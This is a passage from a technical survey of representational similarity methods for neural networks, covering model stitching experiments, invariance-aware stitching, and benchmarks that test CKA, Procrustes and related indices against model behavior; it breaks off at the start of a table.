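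Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on networks with the same architecture but different random starts. With task loss matching, stitched copies of a 20-layer ResNet were nearly as accurate as the receiver at most layers. The worst stitch, after the first convolution, still reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. Task loss matching was most stable when it started from the direct matching solution.

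### The case for stitching

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argued that stitching is a better tool than CKA. Their score is the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's. (They write that a non-negative penalty means the sender's layers are at least as good as the receiver's. By their own definition, this should be non-positive.)

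The stitching penalty is easier to interpret than CKA because it is measured in accuracy. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing the receiver's early layers lowers accuracy by at most 3 points, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and 0.8 has no such meaning. A stitching map can also discard useless activity, such as 1,000 added neurons of random noise, which would lower a layer's CKA with the original. The choice of map determines which differences affect the penalty. Shuffling the positions in an image doesn't change CKA if the layer is flattened, but it raises the penalty if the map is a 1×1 convolution, which can't undo the shuffling.

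The penalty is also asymmetric, so it can show that one representation is better than another. Bansal and colleagues plugged the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, and accuracy improved. Early layers from wider networks improved narrower ones, but not the other way round.

Bansal and colleagues' main finding was that networks trained separately on the same task could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. This held for several convolutional architectures and a vision transformer. It also held when the sender had learned its features without labels, though the penalty rose to as much as 5 points. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. They took the stitching results as evidence for what they call the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful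 networks end up with roughly the same internal representations.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines functional similarity between layers relative to a task and shows that it requires good stitches in both directions. A good stitch from $f$ to $g$ shows only that $f$ provides what $g$ needs for the task.

Stitching is slower than computing a similarity index, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that random variation in training the map makes the results less stable. A more serious problem is that a successful stitch doesn't show that the two networks work alike.

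### Layers that fit almost anywhere

Bansal and colleagues stitched only layers in corresponding positions. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of every network into every block of every other. They expected each sender layer to fit one or two receiver layers.

Instead, each sender layer could be stitched to almost every receiver layer at a smaller relative depth. A layer 60% of the way through the sender worked nearly anywhere in the first 60% of the receiver, with accuracy near 90%. Stitches from an early sender layer to a late receiver layer were less accurate.

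The pattern makes sense given how much processing each input gets. Joining a late sender layer to an early receiver layer repeats some steps, while joining an early one to a late one skips some. By a late layer, the sender has already mostly separated the classes, so the map only has to pass the result through. High accuracy then shows that the sender's layer contains the class information, but not that the receiver's layer had the same role.

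Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Networks might keep more detail about the image than people assume, or the map might give the receiver activations unlike its own that still produce the right answer. To test the second possibility, which they call hacking, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. The distance was usually larger for task loss matching than for direct matching, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had expected, so they left the question open.

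Balogh and Jelasity ran a simpler check by stitching networks to themselves. When a layer is stitched to itself, the correct map is the identity, which leaves the network unchanged, so the layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. They also ran the layer-matching test between separately trained copies, in which CKA scored 96% on ResNet-18 and 35% on the vision transformer.

| Correct matches | ResNet-18, same network | Vision transformer, same network | ResNet-18, different copies | Vision transformer, different copies |
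|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by remaining error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |

For three out of four layers in the vision transformer, task loss matching gave some other layer a higher similarity score than the layer itself. Training started from the direct matching solution, which is the identity when a layer is matched to itself, and moved away from it.

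Part of the contrast with direct matching was to be expected. A layer can always reproduce itself with zero error, so direct matching (the last row) could hardly have scored below 100% within a network. The failures of task loss matching may also come from tiny differences in accuracy. If stitches from many layers all reach about the receiver's accuracy, a few test images decide which one ranks first. The 24% means that the score barely distinguishes between layers, which is a serious problem for a similarity score, but it doesn't mean that other layers are much more similar to a layer than it is to itself.

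### Activations the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task loss matching succeeds by producing activations outside the receiver's normal range. To test this, they built a separate detector for each receiver layer.

1. Run ordinary images through the receiver and record its activations at the layer.
2. Train a new classifier to predict each image's class from these activations.
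3. Run unrelated images through the receiver, and fine-tune the classifier so that it gives their activations a higher energy than normal ones.
4. Compute the energy of the stitched activations and compare it with that of the receiver's own.

The energy of an activation $a$ is

$$E(a)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k(a)},$$

where $z_k$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$. It is low when at least one class gets a high score. The final result is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means that the detector can't tell them apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

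With task loss matching, the value was often close to 1, even for stitches with excellent accuracy. The exceptions were mostly early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. With direct matching, the activations looked abnormal only when accuracy was low.

This supports the hacking explanation that Hernandez and colleagues couldn't confirm. Distance alone doesn't show whether an activation is typical, because a short step in a direction that hardly varies may be more unusual than a long step in a direction that normally varies a lot. But the detector measures only how reliably it can separate two sets of activations, not how different they are, so a small shift that affects every input could also give a value near 1. The experiment also doesn't prove that the abnormal activations make the stitches accurate.

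### Stitching networks that use different information

Most of the experiments so far joined networks trained on the same images. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched networks they knew relied on different information.

The first experiment used handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. One network learned to recognize the digit while the color varied at random, and another learned to recognize the color while the digit varied. The stitching map was then trained on images in which each digit always had its own background color, so either cue gave the right answer. The color network's layers fit into the digit network at every position, and the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

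The color network could have passed on some information about shape without using it, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits from its images. They trained the sender on plain patches of color and the receiver on gray digits. They also trained the map on plain patches, with each color assigned to a digit. The receiver's accuracy on digits was 99.0%. The stitched network's accuracy was 100% at every layer, although none of the images it was given contained a digit.

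Next they replaced the sender with random numbers. They drew one random vector for each class and made thousands of artificial activations by adding noise to it. These also fit into the digit network without loss.

Smith and colleagues tried the same idea with 50-layer ResNets. In one pair, the receiver had learned to recognize ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound), and the sender was an ImageNet classifier given photographs from ten classes. Another pair used Stylized ImageNet, in which the photographs have been repainted so that only shape, not texture, identifies the class. The table shows accuracy for each point where the sender's layers end. The last column is the accuracy Smith and colleagues required to call the two networks compatible.

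| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Before the output layer | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into birdsong | 15% | 19% | 25% | 46% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 5% | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58% | 59% | 62% | 65% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 11% | 11% | 18% | 30% | 45% | 49% | 76% |

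The birdsong result is less striking than it sounds, because the stitch passed only when placed just before the output layer, and because the 88% and the 78% are accuracies on different tasks, one of which may be easier. The noise result is much stronger because random vectors contain no information about photographs.

The experiments also undermine the claim that stitching can show which representation is better. The color network's layers improved the digit network, so by Bansal and colleagues' reasoning they are better than the digit network's own layers. But the digit network's layers also improved the color network at some positions, so requiring a good stitch in both directions wouldn't have exposed the difference between the two. Stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy too, which means the map adds some processing.

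This stitching result is correct under the definition in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. The two networks are functionally similar with respect to the task because either cue is enough when color and digit always go together. But they wouldn't necessarily agree on other images. If red normally goes with 0, the network that relies on color would classify a red 7 as 0, while the one that relies on shape would classify it as 7.

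### Why a linear map is enough

Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, one per class, with centers $m_1,\dots,m_{10}$. Let $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ be activations that make the receiver answer "0", "1" and so on. We want an affine map with

$$m_kM+b=t_k\qquad\text{for every } k .$$

Such a map exists for any choice of targets if the ten centers span nine dimensions, as ten random points in a wide layer will. It sends an activation $m_k+\varepsilon$ to $t_k+\varepsilon M$. If the clusters are tight enough, this is close to $t_k$, and the receiver gives the intended answer.

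This argument holds whatever the clusters represent. They can come from colors, bird species or a random number generator, and any of the $10!$ (about 3.6 million) ways to pair them with the receiver's classes works. Smith and colleagues confirmed this by stitching a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to produce the answer "8". The stitching worked, especially in the later layers. They also found that adding more noise to the artificial clusters lowered accuracy.

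Just before the output layer, the receiver's features don't matter at all. If the output layer computes $aV+c$, the stitched network computes

$$(aM+b)V+c=a(MV)+(bV+c).$$

As long as the ten columns of $V$ are linearly independent, $MV$ can be any matrix of the right size. Training the map is then equivalent to training a linear probe on the sender, and any receiver with ten outputs would give the same result. This may be why Hernandez and colleagues found some high scores when they stitched late layers of a trained sender into late layers of an untrained receiver.

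The clusters don't fully explain the color patches in the earliest layers. A 1×1 convolution applies the same transformation at every position, so it can't turn a uniform patch into the shape of a digit. The receiver must be getting patterns that no digit would produce, which fits what Balogh and Jelasity found with their detector.

### What direct matching fixes

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because it keeps the activations close to those the receiver normally produces. They also tested whether the stitched accuracy from direct matching tracks the accuracy of linear probes, by deleting principal components and comparing layers across seeds as described earlier. The rank correlations were between 0.67 and 0.89 across three datasets and two architectures.

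However, direct matching can miss layers that are interchangeable. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't reach high accuracy with it even after 30 rounds of training, whereas task loss matching took four. They suggest that without information about the task, the map can't prioritize the directions that matter. This can't be the whole explanation for a linear map fitted exactly, because regression fits each of the receiver's neurons separately, so improving the fit for one doesn't worsen it for the others. But regression averages the error over all images and positions. If a neuron's response matters only in a few places, such as the edge of a cat's ear, errors there add little to the average but may still change the network's answer.

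Direct matching also doesn't solve the problem that Smith and colleagues raised. Suppose the sender groups images by color, the receiver groups them by digit, and each digit always has its own color in the training images. Regression then maps each color cluster onto the matching digit cluster. The resulting activations look normal, so the detector would not flag them.

### Training on inputs the sender can't tell apart

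*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) addresses this problem by changing the images used to train the map. The idea is that two networks that use the same information should also ignore the same information.

1. Rebuild each training image $x$ from random noise, much as Jones and colleagues rebuilt images for CKA, to get an image $x'$ with almost the same activations in the sender.
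2. Train the map on the new images, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

The map receives almost the same input for $x'$ as for $x$. If the receiver also responds to both in the same way, the map learns what it would have learned from ordinary images. But if the receiver depends on something that the sender ignores, its response to $x'$ will differ from its response to $x$, and a map trained on such responses will fail on ordinary images. For example, a digit network can distinguish a red 7 from a shapeless red patch that looks the same to a color network.

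The method needs targets from the receiver. These can be its outputs or its activations at the stitch. Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a new option, which is to use its activations at all later layers up to the one before the output. With ordinary labels as targets, the receiver's response to $x'$ plays no part in the training. They used that version as a control, and it gave much the same results as ordinary stitching, so the new images preserve what the sender needs to tell the classes apart.

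They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four senders: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random start, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network that relied on a single colored pixel they had added to each image to indicate its class. The last network was barely better than guessing on images without the pixel. Their score compares the stitched network's class probabilities with the receiver's on each image, which is stricter than comparing accuracy.

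With ordinary stitching, all four senders scored high in the deep layers, whichever target the map trained on, including direct matching. With the new method, the pixel network's score quickly fell to chance, and the other three ranked in the expected order.

In a second experiment, the colored pixels appeared only in the images used to train and test the map, not in either network's own training data. Ordinary stitching still learned to use them. Invariance-aware stitching greatly reduced this effect and often almost eliminated it.

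Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that ordinary networks are functionally similar to robust ones, which are trained to resist misleading changes to their inputs. But invariance-aware stitching showed clear differences between the two kinds, and pairs of robust networks were the most similar. The method's main results also held for other architectures, including vision transformers, and for larger images.

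A low score from this method is harder to interpret than a high one. The rebuilt images may again be unlike the receiver's training images, and the receiver may respond to them erratically even if it uses the same features as the sender on real photographs. The control with ordinary labels doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't involve the receiver's response. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their scores against. They also found no single best target, and targets that allowed higher similarity tended to let the map exploit more unfamiliar cues.

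Model Alignment Search, a method from 2025, instead tests similarity by intervention. It aligns part of each network's activation space and copies that part from one network into the other while they process different inputs. The second network's output should change accordingly. If both networks count objects, for instance, copying a "seven" into a network that has counted four objects should make it continue as if it had counted seven. This test is more specific than accuracy, but how specific depends on what is copied. Copying only the class would probably still succeed between a color network and a digit network, because the clusters can be paired up as before.

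### What a high CKA implies for stitching

A high CKA does limit how badly direct matching can fail. Let $K$ and $L$ be the centered kernel matrices of the sender's activations $X$ and the receiver's activations $Y$, and let $\lambda_1$ be the largest eigenvalue of $K$. A linear map can reproduce the part of $Y$ that lies in the space spanned by the columns of $X$. If $P$ projects onto that space, the squared length of this part is $\mathrm{tr}(PL)$, which is at least $\mathrm{tr}(KL)/\lambda_1$ because no eigenvalue of $K$ exceeds $\lambda_1$. Since $\mathrm{tr}(KL)$ is the numerator of CKA,

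$$\frac{\min_M\|XM-Y\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}\ \le\ 1-\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\cdot\frac{\|K\|_F}{\lambda_1\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_Y}} ,$$

where $\mathrm{PR}_Y$ is the receiver's participation ratio. If both layers have 25 directions of equal variance, the right-hand side is simply $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, so a CKA of 0.96 means that direct matching misses at most 4% of the receiver's variance. For the eleven-neuron layers that share only the large direction, the bound is 9%, which is exactly the share that the map misses.

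The error in the outputs also depends on how strongly the receiver's later layers amplify errors in the activations. If they multiply any difference by at most $\kappa$, the squared error in the outputs is at most $\kappa^2$ times the squared error in the activations. If the receiver relies on the ten small neurons, the missing 9% contains all the information it uses.

The implication holds in only one direction, because two layers with a low CKA may still stitch together without any loss, as Bansal and colleagues found. For example, the stretched rectangle has a CKA of 0.47 with the original, but a linear map converts one into the other perfectly.

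### What a failed stitch shows

Balogh and Jelasity argue that task loss matching can still provide evidence that two layers are *not* functionally similar. The method lets the map raise accuracy in any way it can, so if accuracy stays low, the sender's layer probably doesn't contain the information the receiver needs in a form that such a map can extract.

Another possible reason is that training did not find a good map even though one exists. Smith and colleagues trained each map in the ImageNet experiments for only 20 rounds without tuning, and they suspect that longer training might have made the noise fit into earlier layers too. Repeating the training from several starting points, including the direct matching solution, would make this explanation less likely.

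The required accuracy may also be unattainable. The shape-based network in the last row of the table got only 56% of the Stylized images right on its own, so a stitch from it could hardly have reached 76%. That failure is weak evidence that the two networks are incompatible.

A stitch may also fail because the type of map is too limited. A sender that stored its features in shuffled spatial positions would contain the same information as the original, but no 1×1 convolution could put them back in order. A failed stitch with direct matching is even weaker evidence, because Csiszárik and colleagues found layers where direct matching failed badly but task loss matching, with the same kind of map, worked almost perfectly.

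## Benchmarks that check the scores against behavior

To check a similarity index against behavior, researchers measure how differently the two networks in each of many pairs behave, then see whether the index ranks the pairs in the same order. This is more direct than stitching, which tests what one network's later layers can do with another's activations. In stitching, a trained map can make almost any pair look compatible.

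These benchmarks compare rankings because similarity scores and behavioral differences have different units. Suppose a similarity index and a count of disagreements give these results for four pairs of networks.

| Pair | Distance by the index | Images on which the networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 9% |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the values in each column. Here the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4, so ρ is 0.8. Kendall's τ is the share of row pairs that the two columns put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The columns agree on which row is more different in five of the six pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Both measures run from −1 to 1 and are about 0 for unrelated columns. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret, because the index gets a share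 $(1+\tau)/2$ of the comparisons right.

### Accuracy gaps as the standard

Ding and colleagues built the first large benchmark of this kind. They collected a set of representations and used the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, because two weak models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. They then computed each remaining representation's distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy between them, and correlated the two.

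In some parts of the benchmark, accuracy means a linear probe's accuracy. In others, it means the whole model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data (inputs of a different kind from the training data). The table gives Spearman correlations.

| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: pretraining seed, layer | Matching answers to questions (probe) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
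| Text: pretraining seed, layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Text: pretraining seed, deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Text: fine-tuning seed | Shared-word shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Text: both seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Text: both seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Images: training seed, layer | CIFAR-100 (probe) | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
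| Images: training seed, layer | House numbers (probe) | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Images: training seed | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

PWCCA has no results for images because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

Ding and colleagues conclude that Procrustes does consistently well. Consistency is its main advantage, since it has the highest correlation in only two of the nine rows, both with very low values, but is never more than about 0.05 behind the leader. CKA and PWCCA each fall more than 0.11 behind in at least one row. On text, Procrustes averages 0.58, CKA 0.56 and PWCCA 0.54. On images, neither CKA nor Procrustes clearly wins, because CKA leads by 0.307 to 0.303 but Procrustes leads by 0.235 to 0.217 on Kendall's τ.

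Of the benchmark's 30,480 examples, 26,600 belong to the last row, where neither index did much better than chance. The high correlations in the first three rows are also less impressive than they look, because changing depth or deleting components changes probe accuracy a lot. Even a crude index that counted the layers between two representations, or the components deleted, might do well there.

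The shared-word row is more relevant to users of these indices because it compares the same layer in models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. These are the 100 BERT models whose accuracy on the shortcut test ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. PWCCA was right in 71% of the comparisons, Procrustes in 70% and CKA in 66%, and the differences were statistically significant for most layers. The indices used activations from ordinary sentences, yet they detected a difference in behavior that appears only on unusual sentences. Some of the sensitivity to random seeds that counted against PWCCA in the earlier tests therefore reflects real differences in behavior.

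When pretraining seeds varied too, the signal almost disappeared. On numerical reasoning, the best index was right 54% of the time.

### Twenty-four measures in three domains

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluates far more measures, 24 in total. Its six tests cover 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other).

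Two tests check the similarity scores against the networks' predictions. The researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. Across these pairs, they correlated each measure with the gap in accuracy and with the difference in outputs on individual inputs. They measured the difference in outputs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities to every class and grows as the probabilities differ more.

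The next table covers one architecture per domain (GraphSAGE for graphs, BERT for text and ResNet18 for images), all at the last hidden layer. A positive correlation means that networks with less similar representations behaved more differently.

| Standard | Domain | Best of 24 | Median | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Graphs | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
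| Accuracy gap | Text | 0.35 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| Accuracy gap | Images | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| Output difference | Graphs | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Output difference | Text | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| Output difference | Images | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Chance may explain much of the best results for accuracy gaps. With 45 independent pairs, a measure unrelated to accuracy would typically score about 0.15 above or below zero by chance, and the best of 24 such measures would reach about 0.29. The 45 pairs also come from only ten networks, so they contain less information than independent pairs would. The correlations with output differences are more convincing, at least for graphs and text.

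The other four tests judge a measure against the design of the networks. Three of them group networks by how they were trained, whether on partly random labels, with an artificial clue that reveals the label, or with different amounts of augmentation (altered copies of the training inputs). Networks from the same group should be more similar than networks from different groups. The measure's score on these three tests is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every pair from the same group ranks above every mixed pair. Random ranking gives about 0.44 for two groups of five networks and 0.17 for five groups of five. The last test correlates dissimilarity with the number of layers between two representations in the same network.

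Each cell below gives results for graphs, text and images, in that order. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, compares each input's nearest neighbors in the two representations and divides the number found in both by the number found in at least one.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.43 / 0.35 / 1.00 |
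| Artificial clue | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.55 |

A measure's result on one kind of test can be a poor guide to its result on the other. PWCCA, for example, orders BERT's layers perfectly, but its correlation with BERT's output differences is −0.32, so the pairs it rates as more alike tend to give more different outputs.

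No measure is best for every type of data. Across all tests and datasets, CKA ranks first for text, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity does best on images, measures based on nearest neighbors do well on graphs, and Procrustes is always in the top half. When output differences are the main concern, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for images, RSA for graphs and distance correlation for text. Distance correlation resembles CKA but starts from the distances between inputs instead of their inner products.

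Even these recommendations may be too broad. CKA's correlation with accuracy gaps is 0.36 for ResNet18 but −0.20 for VGG19, another image classifier trained on the same data. Among language models, it is −0.06 for BERT and 0.48 for the larger SmolLM2.

Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of index. The benchmark includes Procrustes distance with and without rescaling the activations to a common size. On graphs, the rescaled version correlates with output differences at 0.63 and the raw version at −0.18. The angular version of Procrustes gets the same results as the rescaled distance in every test, because these tests, like layer matching, depend only on the order of the scores.

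### Comparing individual answers

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared the behavior of 19 vision models in more detail. They trained a linear readout on each model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output, and compared the readouts' answers on 20 datasets, including silhouettes, repainted photographs, faces and flowers.

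They measured behavioral similarity in ten ways, such as correlating the class probabilities or checking whether two models confuse the same classes. Another of their measures, Cohen's κ, corrects for chance agreement. Two models that are each right on 90% of images will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them if their errors are unrelated. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

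Linear CKA and Procrustes tracked behavior best among eight common similarity indices. Linear predictivity, a measure popular in neuroscience that uses regression to predict one model's activations from another's, tracked it only moderately. The behavioral measures also agreed with each other more than the similarity indices did, which suggests that conclusions depend more on the choice of index than on the choice of behavioral measure.

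There are two reasons not to read too much into CKA's success here. First, the models included untrained copies of four architectures, whose answers differ greatly from those of trained models, so an index could do well partly by separating the two groups. Procrustes separated them clearly, but linear predictivity didn't. Second, the benchmark measured behavior with new linear readouts, which gives CKA an advantage because it equals the average agreement between strongly penalized linear readouts over random tasks.

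An index that separates types of model well may not be the best at tracking behavior. In one of the comparisons by Bo and colleagues, soft matching, which pairs individual neurons but lets each have several partial partners, separated convolutional networks from transformers better than the other indices did. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) judges indices by how well they separate model families, using 35 vision models. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds that a combination of several indices recovers known groups of models and brain regions better than any single index. Such groups are a reasonable standard for classifying models, but two models from different families may still give the same answers.

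In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) disabled groups of neurons in a network and tested whether the similarity scores reflected the change in the network's own performance, which they could measure without training a new readout. They also measured the change in what a linear probe could decode, since the network may not use all of that information. Procrustes and CKA tracked function better than the CCA-based indices did. Because the researchers caused each change, this is stronger evidence of a link to function than a correlation across separately trained networks, although disabling neurons produces changes that ordinary training might not.

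### New measures on the same benchmarks

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, tried to improve on existing indices by treating similarities between inputs as a random walk. They turn each centered kernel matrix $K$ into

$$P=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha K,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $\alpha$ is small enough that no entry is negative. Each row of $P$ adds up to 1, so its entries can serve as the probabilities of moving from one input to another. The matrix power $P^t$ then describes $t$ steps of the walk. Their multi-scale CKA compares these powers for two networks, and $t=1$ gives ordinary CKA.

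The effect of taking more steps is simpler than the random walk suggests. The rows and columns of $K$ add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish:

$$P^t=\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+\alpha^tK^t .$$

Centering removes the first term, so multi-scale CKA is the cosine between $K^t$ and $L^t$, where $L$ is the other network's centered kernel matrix. A shared direction with variance $v$ gets weight $v^{2t}$ instead of $v^2$. With two steps, the large direction in the eleven-neuron example counts 100 million times as much as each small one. Ordinary CKA already depends mostly on the largest components, so multi-scale CKA should give similar results.

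A second idea is to multiply the matrices $P$ of several layers and compare the products. By the same algebra, this amounts to comparing products of kernel matrices, so a pattern has a strong influence only if it is strong in all the chosen layers. The table compares the best new variant with the best of the 24 existing measures.

| Model and standard | Best existing | Best new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy gap | 0.35 | 0.43 |
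| BERT, output difference | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| SmolLM2, accuracy gap | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| SmolLM2, output difference | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ResNet18, accuracy gap | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ResNet101, accuracy gap | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| VGG11, accuracy gap | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| VGG19, accuracy gap | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The gain for SmolLM2's outputs is large, but the others are small or negative. The best variant differs from row to row, and the best choice of layers depends on the test. Layers spread over the whole network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for outputs. Anyone who chooses a variant and its layers by their results on these 45 pairs will overestimate how well that choice would work on new networks.

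Comparing several layers also helped on the hardest part of the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, where both seeds vary. The correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numerical reasoning. (Khandait and Gerken label these values Kendall's τ, but the values they report for the older indices match Ding and colleagues' Spearman correlations.) Differences between models may therefore be easier to detect across several layers than in one.

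In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) try to make similarity scores faster to compute rather than more accurate. They train a separate network to predict the scores from the weights and structure of the computation that leads to each layer, without running the compared models on any inputs. Once this network is trained, each comparison is about 37 times faster.

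Most of the scores it predicts are indices such as CKA, so even a perfect prediction would repeat their mistakes. But Lin and colleagues also used it to choose five stitches from 20 candidates, and these lost less accuracy than those chosen by competing methods. The version that predicted similarity scores better didn't always choose better stitches, which again shows that a more accurate similarity score isn't necessarily more useful for a functional purpose.

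### Similar language models working together

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, examined how language models behave with each other instead of whether they behave alike. They formed all 276 possible pairs from 23 models, including each model paired with itself, and computed linear CKA from about 1,000 texts. The pairs then played four games that reward cooperation and did four creative tasks.

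Pairs of models with higher CKA cooperated better. In one game, a model gives a one-word hint and its partner guesses the secret word. Correct guesses were about 66% higher at the highest observed CKA than at the lowest. The fitted increase in earnings as CKA goes from 0 to 1 was 35% in a game where players contribute to a shared pot and 30% in one where they divide a dollar. In a game of guessing two-thirds of the average number, the increase was only 4.5%.

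Similar pairs also produced less varied work. When pairs wrote ten haiku, the number of distinct ideas fell by about 3.4 as CKA rose from 0 to 1, with no significant change in quality.

CKA might predict earnings only because similar models make similar choices. When Potter and colleagues controlled for the difference between the players' choices, CKA still predicted earnings in the pot and dollar games, but not in the number game. CKA also remained significant after they controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) or differed in size. But they had no way to measure overlap in training data, which could produce both similar activations and better cooperation.

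The lowest CKA score, 0.106, was between two Gemma 3 models that differ mainly in size, although models from the same family generally scored higher. A few dominant inputs could cause such a low score. The main score also averages over all pairs of layers, so a model whose layers differ greatly scores low even when compared with itself. But the trends held for debiased CKA and for a version that matches each layer with its most similar counterpart, so neither small-sample bias nor the averaging explains them. The study is good evidence that CKA can predict something about behavior in this group of models, but not that making two models more similar would make them cooperate.

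### Problems with the standard

A low correlation may reflect a flaw in the behavioral standard rather than in the index. Accuracy gaps are the weakest standard, because they miss differences between networks that make equally many but different errors, and because they are noisy. If two classifiers have the same true accuracy but exactly one is right on 6% of inputs, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about $\sqrt{0.06/1000}$, or 0.8 percentage points, on 1,000 test inputs. Networks that differ only in their seed may have true gaps smaller than that, and then no index could predict the order of the measured gaps. This noise is probably one reason most measures did better with output differences than with accuracy gaps.

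Output differences are more informative, but they still depend on the test inputs. The BERT models in the shared-word row performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, so a benchmark that used only those would have counted them as nearly the same. The index depends on its inputs too. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that similarity measured on one dataset may not carry over to another. Potter and colleagues, however, found that the link to cooperation was about equally strong across their four sets of texts.

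Rank correlation also assumes that the more two networks' representations differ, the more their behavior does. Theory gives reason to doubt this, since linear networks can compute the same function with very different hidden representations. In experiments reported in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, the probability that two networks were functionally similar approached 1 as their representational similarity approached 1, but many pairs with low representational similarity were functionally similar too. Rank correlation counts those pairs against the index even if every high score is trustworthy. The share of high-scoring pairs that behave differently would be more useful to someone who wants to rely on high scores.

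### Why the two kinds of test disagree

CKA is the best-known example of a measure that matches layers well, while Procrustes has a reputation for tracking behavior. The eleven-neuron example shows how both reputations could be deserved. Suppose retraining with a new seed preserves the large direction but replaces all ten small ones. Suppose also that moving to a later layer preserves the small directions but changes the large one, so its old and new versions have a correlation of 0.9. The table compares the original layer with three others.

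| Index | Same layer, retrained copy | Later layer, retrained copy | Later layer, same network |
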